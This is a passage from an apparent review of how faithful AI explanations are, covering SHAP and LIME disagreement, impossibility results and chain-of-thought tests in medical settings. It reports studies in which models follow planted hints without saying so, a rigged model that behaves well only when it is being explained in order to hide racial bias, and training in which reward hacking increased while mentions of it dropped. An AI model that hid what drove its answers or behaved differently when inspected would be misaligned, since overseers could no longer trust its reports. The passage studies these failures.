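A result like this has two possible causes. The network may have recognised the device from something else in the picture, in which case the map was faithful and gave a useful warning. Or the network may have looked at the device and the map was wrong. The researchers say they can't tell from their test which happened, so a hospital could reject a sound network because of a bad map. The study measured whether saliency maps match a radiologist's view of the disease, although it is often cited as evidence that the maps are unfaithful. Whether they match is still worth knowing if a product shows doctors the map as the location of the disease.

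### When methods disagree

Researchers can also compare two explanations of the same output without knowing the correct one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The data scientists minded when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, their order of importance, or the direction of their effects, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

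To see how often explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues applied six of them to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS had rated that person high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts by importance tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. The methods agreed even less on a model that sorts news articles by topic. In their lists of the top 11 words, most pairs had the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

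The explanation methods showed both their highest and lowest agreement on images. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of a picture similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings of single pixels by two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. The two groups disagreed strongly with each other, as we should expect, because the first gives slopes and the second gives contributions. These are different quantities, like the 50 points and the 35 points for lactate in the sepsis example, and both can be true of the model.

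But people read them all as "importance" and have no good way to choose between them. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One data scientist in the interviews described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against refusal. The data scientist would trust the model given the first explanation but not the second. That amounts to choosing an explanation because it makes sense, then trusting the model because its explanation makes sense.

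Clinicians may not care much whether explanations conflict. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses, who were not much concerned about such conflicts as long as the alert was accurate.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. This might help by producing simpler models. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

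A single method can also give different results for models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* trained networks to read electrocardiograms, changing only the random numbers used to start training. All performed well, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. The maps may still be faithful, since the networks may have learned different ways to do the task. But a cardiologist shouldn't take a bright patch on one map as a discovery about the heart, because another network's map might not show it.

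### Hiding the use of race

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues asked whether a dishonest developer could control what an explanation shows. They imagined a company that wants to sell a racially biased model to courts. Customers and regulators can send inputs to the model and run LIME or SHAP on it, and they won't approve it if they find the bias.

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model look nothing like real people. LIME might add random noise to a defendant's record and produce somebody with 2.7 previous offences. A model that can recognise such copies can behave well whenever it is being explained. Slack and colleagues built one from three parts:

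1. A biased model, which rated defendants as high risk if they were African-American and low risk if they were not, and used nothing else.
2. A harmless model, which used only one or two made-up inputs that had no connection with race.
3. A detector, trained to tell real defendants from altered copies. It sent real people to the biased model and altered copies to the harmless one.

They tested it on the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, holding out a tenth for the test. The version designed to fool LIME gave every real defendant in the test the same rating as the biased model, yet LIME ranked the made-up input first in every case. For one defendant, the weight of race went from −0.42 to zero, and the made-up input received a weight of the same size.

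SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise moved race out of first place for 84% of the defendants with one made-up input and for 67% with two. The disguised model also matched the biased one on only 91% of real defendants. Slack and colleagues think SHAP is harder to fool because its values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several inputs.

The attack works only if the developer knows which method the inspector will use, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The detector also has to be fairly accurate. *SHLIME* (2025) returned to the COMPAS experiment and proposed a defence. Even without one, an inspector could have caught this model by ignoring the explanations and tabulating its ratings of real people by race, since it rated every African-American defendant as high risk and nobody else. A subtler bias would be harder to find that way, particularly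 if race were correlated with legitimate inputs.

The experiment means that a clean LIME or SHAP report from a supplier is weak evidence that a model ignores race, though it doesn't suggest that any company has deliberately fooled these methods. Gradient methods don't depend on altered copies in the same way, but they can also be manipulated. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others that changed an image's saliency map at will by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice.

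### What an explanation can rule out

These experiments don't rule out a better method. But in their paper on when explanations are informative, Günther and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental, because a short explanation of one case can't reveal much about a model that might be arbitrarily complicated.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient a risk of 70%. The explanation is a gradient, which says that at her level of lactate the risk rises by 10 percentage points per unit. Let x be the change in lactate from her present level. The obvious model that fits this is

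f(x) = 0.7 + 0.1x

but so does

g(x) = f(x) − 0.3(1 − cos 100x).

At x = 0 the cosine is 1, so g subtracts nothing and also gives 70%. The slope of the cosine is zero there, so g has the same slope as f. If the lactate rises by 0.031, a change that would vanish if the laboratory rounded to one decimal place, the cosine falls to almost −1 and g subtracts nearly 0.6. Then f gives a risk of about 70% and g about 10%. If the hospital's threshold is 50%, f sends an alert and g doesn't.

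The doctor has a correct prediction and a correct explanation, but she still can't tell which of these models she is using. In g, risk rises with lactate only until x reaches about 0.00003, and then it starts to fall.

Günther and colleagues turn this into a definition. Start with F, the set of all models that the doctor thinks she might be dealing with. Her patient's prediction narrows it to F_predict, the models that give this patient this risk. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that would also get this explanation. Then draw a random sample S of other patients and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

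Pr(F_explain on S is smaller than F_predict on S) > 0.

An explanation must have some chance of ruling out a combination of outputs that the prediction alone left possible. This is a very weak requirement. If an explanation doesn't meet it, the doctor learns nothing certain from the explanation about how the model would treat any sample of other patients.

Gradients fail this test if the model could be any smooth function, even if the doctor knows a limit on how steep the function can be. Suppose she knows that the risk never changes faster than 100 points per unit of lactate. She can then infer from the prediction of 70% at x = 0 that the risk at x = 0.031 is between about 67% and 73%. Learning that the slope at x = 0 is 10 points per unit doesn't narrow that range, because the slope could change just past x = 0 to anything within the limit.

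It helps to limit the curvature, which is how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of x, with risk measured from 0 to 1, the true risk can differ from 0.7 + 0.1x by at most x²/2. At x = 0.031 this is about 0.0005, so the risk must be within 0.05 percentage points of 70.3%. That rules out g, whose curvature reaches 3,000. Any model that dropped to 10% so quickly would need a curvature of at least 1,200.

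The explanation is now useful. With both limits and the slope, the doctor can be sure that the alert would remain if the lactate were up to 0.54 units lower or 0.74 units higher. With the limits and the prediction but no explanation, she could be sure of this only for changes of up to 0.2 units in either direction.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
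|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even with a limit on its slope | both slope and curvature have known limits |
| SHAP, marginal version | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that need not be the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |

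An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% is informative for trees of any depth because it guarantees the output for a whole group of patients. The closest possible counterfactual is also informative, because no patient more similar to the original one can have a different output. But software rarely guarantees that an anchor's precision is exactly 100% or that a counterfactual is the closest possible.

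In the uninformative cases, collecting explanations for any finite number of patients doesn't help the doctor (for anchors, this assumes that the rules don't overlap). A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation by changing its behaviour only in a tiny region, and its behaviour elsewhere can be anything. This matters because analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to describe a model as a whole.

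One objection is that real models are less erratic than g, since nobody would deliberately train a sepsis model to behave that way. The theorems also count only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An explanation might still make some models much less likely than others, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave for future work. The objection seems fair, but it depends on the model being reasonably smooth, which the explanation doesn't establish. Someone has to check that separately and tell the doctor. Knowing that a model is made of small decision trees isn't enough, because many small trees added together can change direction as often as one deep tree.

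The positive results are also weaker than they sound. For trees of limited depth, the proof uses about as many patients as the tree could have end points, which is around a million for a tree 20 levels deep. An explanation can be informative in this sense and still be useless in practice. Günther and colleagues say that being informative is necessary but not sufficient. Their results cover only data in tables, not images or text.

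The framework also helps with the long-standing complaint that explanations are unstable. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, says that nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations even when the prediction is the same, and attributes this to approximating a complex function with a simple one. Sometimes the model itself is responsible. Subtracting a tiny ripple, 0.001 × sin(1000x), from f changes no prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But the slope at x = 0 becomes −0.9, which suggests that the risk falls steeply as lactate rises, and the slope at x = 0.003 becomes about +1.1. Both slopes are correct, but they describe the ripple rather than the trend the doctor wanted to know about.

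### Which way does the risk go?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) had already proved a negative result about more specific questions, such as whether a patient's risk would go up or down if her lactate rose slightly, or whether the model is sensitive to lactate at all near her present value. They studied methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. The values assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when inputs don't interact, each input's value depends on that input alone.

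The problem is easy to see when lactate is the model's only input. If the baseline risk is 10% and the patient's risk is 70%, lactate must get a value of 60 points, because the values have to add up to the difference. It gets 60 whether the risk is still rising at her lactate level, has levelled off, or has started to fall. If her risk equals the baseline, lactate gets zero, even if a small change in lactate would make the risk jump.

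Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models with many inputs by treating it as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attribution, picks one of two hypotheses, such as "rising" or "falling", and is scored on how often they are right in the worst case under each. For a class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading SHAP values or integrated gradients can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. Part of the problem is that the values add up to the right total, a property that Lundberg and Lee had offered in SHAP's favour. This makes each value depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the patient.

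People do draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect" on the trial's measure of patients' survival, though a value near zero doesn't show this.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend gradients over SHAP for very small changes, while Günther and colleagues call gradients uninformative. The function g shows that both are right. Its gradient correctly gives the direction in which risk changes at x = 0, but it is not a reliable guide to any other patient's risk, however similar the patient. The two papers also set different standards. SHAP values for a shallow tree are informative because they rule something out, but what they rule out may be irrelevant to whether this patient's risk would rise.

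Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, including images, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients could fail on average, not only in the worst case. This answers the objection that only unusual models make the methods fail.

They suggest deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model many times to test it. For example, to find out whether an X-ray model uses a hospital's watermark, you could change the watermark on many images and see whether the predictions change. They found that this can work better than more elaborate methods. It requires access to the model, which a hospital may have but a defendant usually won't.

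### Debugging and exploration

Günther and colleagues think local explanations are still a reasonable heuristic for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

In the LIME paper's atheism classifier, for example, the weight on "Posting" didn't prove anything about how the program would treat other messages, but it gave the developer something to check. She could delete the message headers and run the program again, which would have taken only an afternoon if the explanation had turned out to be misleading.

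A doctor who sees "high lactate" beside an alert can repeat the blood test to check the number, but the result won't show whether the model relied on that number or what the model would have done with a slightly different patient. She has to decide about treatment before anyone could find out.

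## Can a language model explain its own advice?

A language model can give the doctor reasons in ordinary English, which a list of SHAP values can't. If the doctor asks about the patient with high lactate, the model might answer that the patient probably has sepsis and needs antibiotics now, because her lactate is 4.2 and her blood pressure is falling. Getting these reasons doesn't require a separate explanation method.

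The reasons a language model gives for its advice are also model output. MYCIN explained its advice by printing the rule it was applying. A language model instead writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting one piece of text after another, and nothing in that procedure makes it look up how it arrived at the advice. It also learned to explain things largely from explanations that people wrote, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that this would make its explanations plausible without making them faithful.

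Many models also write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that comes before or with the answer. It often improves the answer, and it looks like a record of how the model got there. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that people shouldn't treat it as such a record without further checks, though 14 of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample did.

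### Justification, report and working

The doctor could take the sentence about lactate and blood pressure in three ways.

When a model recommends antibiotics and cites two readings, a clinician could treat its explanation as a justification. She can then check the readings against the patient's record and see whether the hospital's guideline recommends antibiotics for such a patient. A judge's clerk could do the same with a memo that recommends cash bail and cites a pending charge and a section of the statute. If the facts are right and the guideline or statute supports the conclusion, the advice has some support regardless of how the model produced it.

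This kind of checking takes expertise. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three commercial models' answers to 30 medical questions from the public. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

A justification can pass every factual check and still omit what decided the model's recommendation. Every line of the bail memo could be true, and the model might still have recommended release if the defendant had a different name. The clerk wouldn't discover this by looking up the citations; someone would have to change the name and run the model again.

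The sentence could also mean that the lactate and the blood pressure led the model to its answer. The patient's record can't confirm that, because the claim is about the model.

Finally, the sentence could be part of the model's working, like the figures a person writes down during a long multiplication. The model uses its earlier text to produce what follows, so the answer may have depended on that sentence. This can make the working worth reading, even if it is incomplete.

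Barez and colleagues set four conditions for calling a chain of thought faithful. Each step must matter to the answer, so a step fails if it could be reversed without changing the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning. The text must disclose every critical factor, though it need not describe every internal calculation. The reasoning must also be sound, but they hesitate over this condition because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would show that.

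### Planted hints

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer without understanding the model's internals by adding something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. They confirm that the answer changes, then check whether the explanation mentions what they added.

In a 2023 experiment that Barez and colleagues summarise, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

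In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried a more direct hint on reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought. They added an answer to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model used a hint but wrote that it saw no hints in the question.

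Training for reasoning seems to make a model's explanations more faithful. According to Barez and colleagues, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the result depends on the test, so neither is a general measure of the model's faithfulness.

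Afolabi and colleagues repeated both kinds of test on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The position of the correct option in the examples now had almost no effect. But when a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" gave the wrong answer, the models followed it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers identified mentions by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle ones.

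A model that follows an explicit hint may just be doing what its training encourages, and doctors don't normally tell software the answer. But patient records contain misleading statements, such as a wrong diagnosis that staff copied from one note to the next until it looked like established history. With this problem in mind, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and in the other it simply asserted that the wrong option was correct.

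The study tested GPT-5.4 and two models whose full chain of thought can be read. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option and, for a subset of 1,153 questions, how often its visible answer mentioned the planted sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: false evidence | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Mentioned the false evidence | Mentioned the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
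| R1-14B (small) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the false evidence did, and the answers mentioned it less. An assertion from an authority moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 when the same assertion came from the patient.

When an answer doesn't mention a planted sentence, a doctor reading it can't tell whether the model ignored the sentence or followed it. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong option in 61% of the answers that didn't mention the bare assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention the false evidence.

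In the two models that expose their chains of thought, 81% to 98% of the chains mentioned the planted sentence, a much higher share than among the answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad then had a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for answers that had been steered by something other than the clinical evidence. With a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean answers, it caught 46% of the steered answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, but at most 18% when it read any model's visible answer. When it was also given a description of the warning signs, it caught at best 78% from a chain of thought and 32% from a visible answer. That description came from the same data, so performance on new cases may be worse.

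OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full chain of thought of their leading models. A hospital that builds a tool on one of these models would rely on the visible answer, which in this study was less informative than the chain of thought.

One objection to all these tests is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). This seems right in some cases. A colleague's remark might make a doctor look again at an electrocardiogram, and what she then sees could be her real reason for the diagnosis, even if she never mentions the remark.

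Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each chain off at successive points, attached the beginning to the same question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any influence from the planted sentence therefore had to come through the attached text. With false evidence, the typical chance of the planted answer reached 50% about a third of the way through the text, compared with nearly three quarters of the way through with a bare assertion.

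So these chains of thought led the model to the answer, but they were incomplete as reports. There were no ordinary chains of thought for comparison, so the late rise after a bare assertion might only mean that models commit to an answer late.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes and reworded the steps, among other changes. Rewording tests for a hidden code, because a code that depends on exact wording shouldn't survive a paraphrase. The results did not match the pattern expected from a hidden code, and they concluded that any such code was not an important source of the models' accuracy.

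The results of such tests vary with the model and how its reasoning is damaged. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that answers depended more on the written reasoning when the model split a question into smaller ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of the reasoning usually did less harm than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied. Larger models depended less than smaller ones on the last part of the reasoning.

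Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied the idea to medical exam questions, testing 14 models, most of them small or a few years old. In half of their experiments, they left the question unchanged and damaged the reasoning, for example by cutting it in half, deleting a step or replacing a key word. The median change in accuracy was about zero. For nine of the models, they also compared accuracy with and without a chain of thought, and the median difference was less than half a percentage point.

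In the other half, they edited the question. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and a small Llama model correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

Across the 11 models whose reasoning was available to read, the written reasoning did not include a change in age, sex, severity or a negated finding, and the answer stayed the same, in 72.9% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible. But it is worrying that the reasoning rarely included the new fact. In roughly another one in six cases, the answer changed but the reasoning did not include the edit.

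Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning could still be useful to a doctor as a justification if it cites facts she can check.

But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use its written reasoning, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can solve it again. Barez and colleagues describe models that reach the same result by several internal routes, so that when researchers block one, another takes over. The two lactate machines posed the same difficulty. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because damage to the written reasoning may itself cause errors, as holes in an X-ray can.

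Afolabi and colleagues removed evidence from the question instead. They had each model quote the part of the question that supported each step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. With the silver hair blanked out, a model could still infer the right diagnosis from the other signs.

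Exam questions may also require less step-by-step reasoning than other tasks. Barez and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. A model might depend much more on its written steps when it calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function than when it recalls which drug prevents altitude sickness. If so, a hospital would have to test faithfulness separately for each task.

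### Training on what a model writes

Developers could try to train models to write more faithful reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite an attempt by Tanneru and colleagues that penalised inconsistencies. It partly succeeded, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that didn't reflect the cause of the answer. Training that acts on the written reasoning can also make it less informative.

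Google found an example of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, called reward hacking. In this run, the training acted directly on the model's chain of thought.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's chain of thought during training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

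In a comparable run without pressure on the chain of thought, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure suppressed the mentions, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result from Baker and colleagues, whose models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

Medical suppliers might create the same problem with good intentions. Suppose a company asks doctors to rate its model's written reasoning and trains the model to get higher ratings. If the model sometimes relies on a billing code, and doctors mark down any reasoning that mentions one, the model could learn to stop mentioning the code while still relying on it. Google did not test this scenario, but a hospital that wants to use the chain of thought as evidence should ask whether the supplier trained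 on it.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests examine a model from the outside. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a model's internal activity to try to find out what it computes. A language model spreads information over many internal values, and each value helps represent many things. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite this activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features match an idea that a person can name. Researchers can then use circuit tracing to follow how features affect one another and the output.

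In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues report that the model combined features that carry out addition with features that act like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

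This explanation correctly justifies the answer, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that it is 95. But it is wrong as a description of how the model reached that answer, or at least leaves out much of what happened. Readers couldn't discover this from the text, since both the method and the answer are right.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a model handled a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote what looked like a calculation that led to 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the result would be 4. A clinical equivalent would be a model that reads "probable sepsis" in a referral note and then picks out findings to support it. Here, studying the model's internals shows which steps it wrote to fit the answer, which a planted-hint test can't do.

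A clinical recommendation is much harder to trace than a sum. The model may read pages of notes and write several paragraphs, but most current methods analyse one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Barez and colleagues note that reasoning usually runs over longer stretches of text. They also report that the detailed methods often scale poorly to large models, while those that need less computation give only coarse or correlational results. For example, a correlational method might show that a model's activity contains information about the patient's ethnicity, but not whether that information affected the recommendation.

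To test that, researchers would have to alter the activity that represents ethnicity and see whether the recommendation changed. Because the model spreads information widely, the change may also affect other information. They would also need access to the model's internals, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a commercial model over the internet.

Some researchers are trying to build language models that are easier to trace. Gao and colleagues trained models with most of their internal connections set to zero, and found compact circuits in them more easily. But such a model would have to be much larger to match an ordinary model's abilities, which Barez and colleagues consider currently impractical for modern language models.

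Even a complete trace would need shortening before a doctor could use it at the bedside. A person or another model would have to choose which of its many features to mention, and the short version could still leave out the one that determined the recommendation.

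## Why has the research not settled on definitions and tests?

Researchers can test a new method of predicting sepsis by running it on past patients and counting how many cases it catches, but they have no comparable count for a new method of explaining sepsis alerts. Deletion tests, randomisation tests and doctors' opinions can each favour a different method, and researchers don't agree on what a correct explanation would contain. Lipton criticised the lack of an agreed definition in 2016, and *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) was still comparing rival definitions.

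Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers built explanation methods before deciding what the methods were for, so nobody can properly compare new results with old ones or build on them. They support this with a study of published papers and a survey of people who use explanation methods.

### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability. The papers came from six meetings of the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025.

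| What the paper claimed to contain | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method, as its main contribution | 77% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

These figures describe what the papers claimed, so the 56% includes weak tests of faithfulness as well as good ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues got similar results for 187 papers from two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language, but formal definitions were even rarer and about one paper in five had a user study.

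To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88% of them. An error rate of 12% matters most where the reported percentages are small. If the model were wrong 12% of the time on every question, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if no paper contained one. The errors are probably not spread so evenly, because recognising a user study takes less judgement than deciding whether a paper has defined explainability.

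The wording of the questions also affects the results. The only alternative to proposing a new method was mainly analysing existing ones, and neither answer suits a paper whose main contribution is a definition or a benchmark. The question about definitions asked for a mathematical one, although Moshkovitz and colleagues say a clear statement in words can be enough. The mix of papers matters too. By their own description, half were mainly about models built to be interpretable and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations. The percentages combine these groups, but the criticism is aimed at post-hoc methods.

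Other counts of user studies vary widely. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of these had tested an explanation method on people. That is 0.7% of the total, which is best read as a minimum because the search would miss an abstract that said "twelve radiologists read the scans with and without heat maps". Suh and colleagues also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers, of which one in five evaluated their method with users and one in three offered only anecdotes.

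Some of the user studies were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many studies, participants did little more than say whether they found the output explainable, or they compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

### What practitioners do

The survey of 34 researchers and practitioners shows how people choose a method when there is no agreed test. The respondents named 40 methods. Twenty-four respondents used feature attribution, in 16 different versions. Eighteen chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 said rigorous research supported their method.

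To check whether the explanations were correct, 15 papers compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not check. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, which treats plausibility as faithfulness.

The survey is small, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia. Only about one in ten worked in healthcare, so it provides little evidence about hospitals and less about courts. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out nine other people who had used only interpretable models, because most of the questions concerned post-hoc methods. Three of those nine also said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so this difficulty isn't confined to post-hoc methods.

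### Why the results don't add up

Suppose two teams explain the same sepsis alert and assign lactate different scores. Unless each team says what its scores are meant to measure, a reader can't tell whether the results conflict. Both methods get published, and a third team adds another. Researchers can't rule out any of the three because no team has said what would count as failure.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* identifies the same problem and calls the reasoning circular. The LIME paper, for example, never defines which inputs LIME should highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important.

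Researchers also have little incentive to change this. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that conferences can accept a paper just because its method is new, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability research actionable, more than a fifth of the submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

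Moshkovitz and colleagues see four gaps in the groundwork: definitions, properties, evaluation and use. LIME illustrates the lack of definitions. For the sepsis patient, the number LIME gave lactate depended on how much weight it put on copies less similar to the original. Nobody has specified what this setting should control in the explanation, so nobody can say which number is right.

They contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which have the clear goal of finding the smallest change to the input that alters the output. But someone still has to define "smallest", and Wachter and colleagues' results for law students depended heavily on that choice.

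Researchers also need to say which properties an explanation must have for its purpose. A saliency map may correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram, but if the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map doesn't help her decide whether it is malignant or what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues give this as an example of a correct but incomplete explanation. Some researchers call a list of SHAP values "complete" because the values add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, but the list can still omit information the doctor needs.

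Researchers evaluate explanations by proving theorems about them, computing scores for them and sometimes studying people using them, but they rarely check whether people do better with explanations that score better. For example, a developer might report that a method's explanations are stable, meaning that they barely change when the input barely changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues would treat the value of stability as a hypothesis to test for each task. A hospital could test whether doctors dismiss more false sepsis alerts when the explanations are more stable. If so, researchers could use the stability score instead of testing doctors again in some later studies.

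Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore the existing scores because nobody has shown that the scores matter in real work. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask respondents why they hadn't used the scores.

Finally, an explanation may reveal a problem to someone who can't fix it. A clinician who learns that a sepsis model relies on antibiotic orders can't retrain the model, and may have no way to pass her objection to someone who can. Developers have more control, but they may not know how to use an explanation to change the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler techniques.

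### A checklist for papers

They condense their advice into five questions for anyone who writes or reviews a paper on explainability:

1. Does it define precisely what it aims to explain, for whom and for what use?
2. Could an experiment show that its main claim is false?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated aim, instead of offering a picture as proof?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, instead of a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
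5. Did the researchers test the method with its intended users in a real setting, or with a substitute that they had validated for that task?

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that no single paper may meet all five criteria, but say that earlier work has met each one separately. A paper claiming that heat maps help radiologists trust a model would do badly on the second and fourth questions. If it claimed instead that radiologists miss fewer tumours with the maps, it would do well on both, and a trial could prove the claim wrong.

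The checklist omits the question of whether something simpler would work just as well. Orgad and colleagues include this question in their own checklist because researchers often compare explanation methods only with one another. For a sepsis alert, an obvious comparison would be showing the doctor the latest laboratory results with no explanation.

### Explanations in cancer imaging

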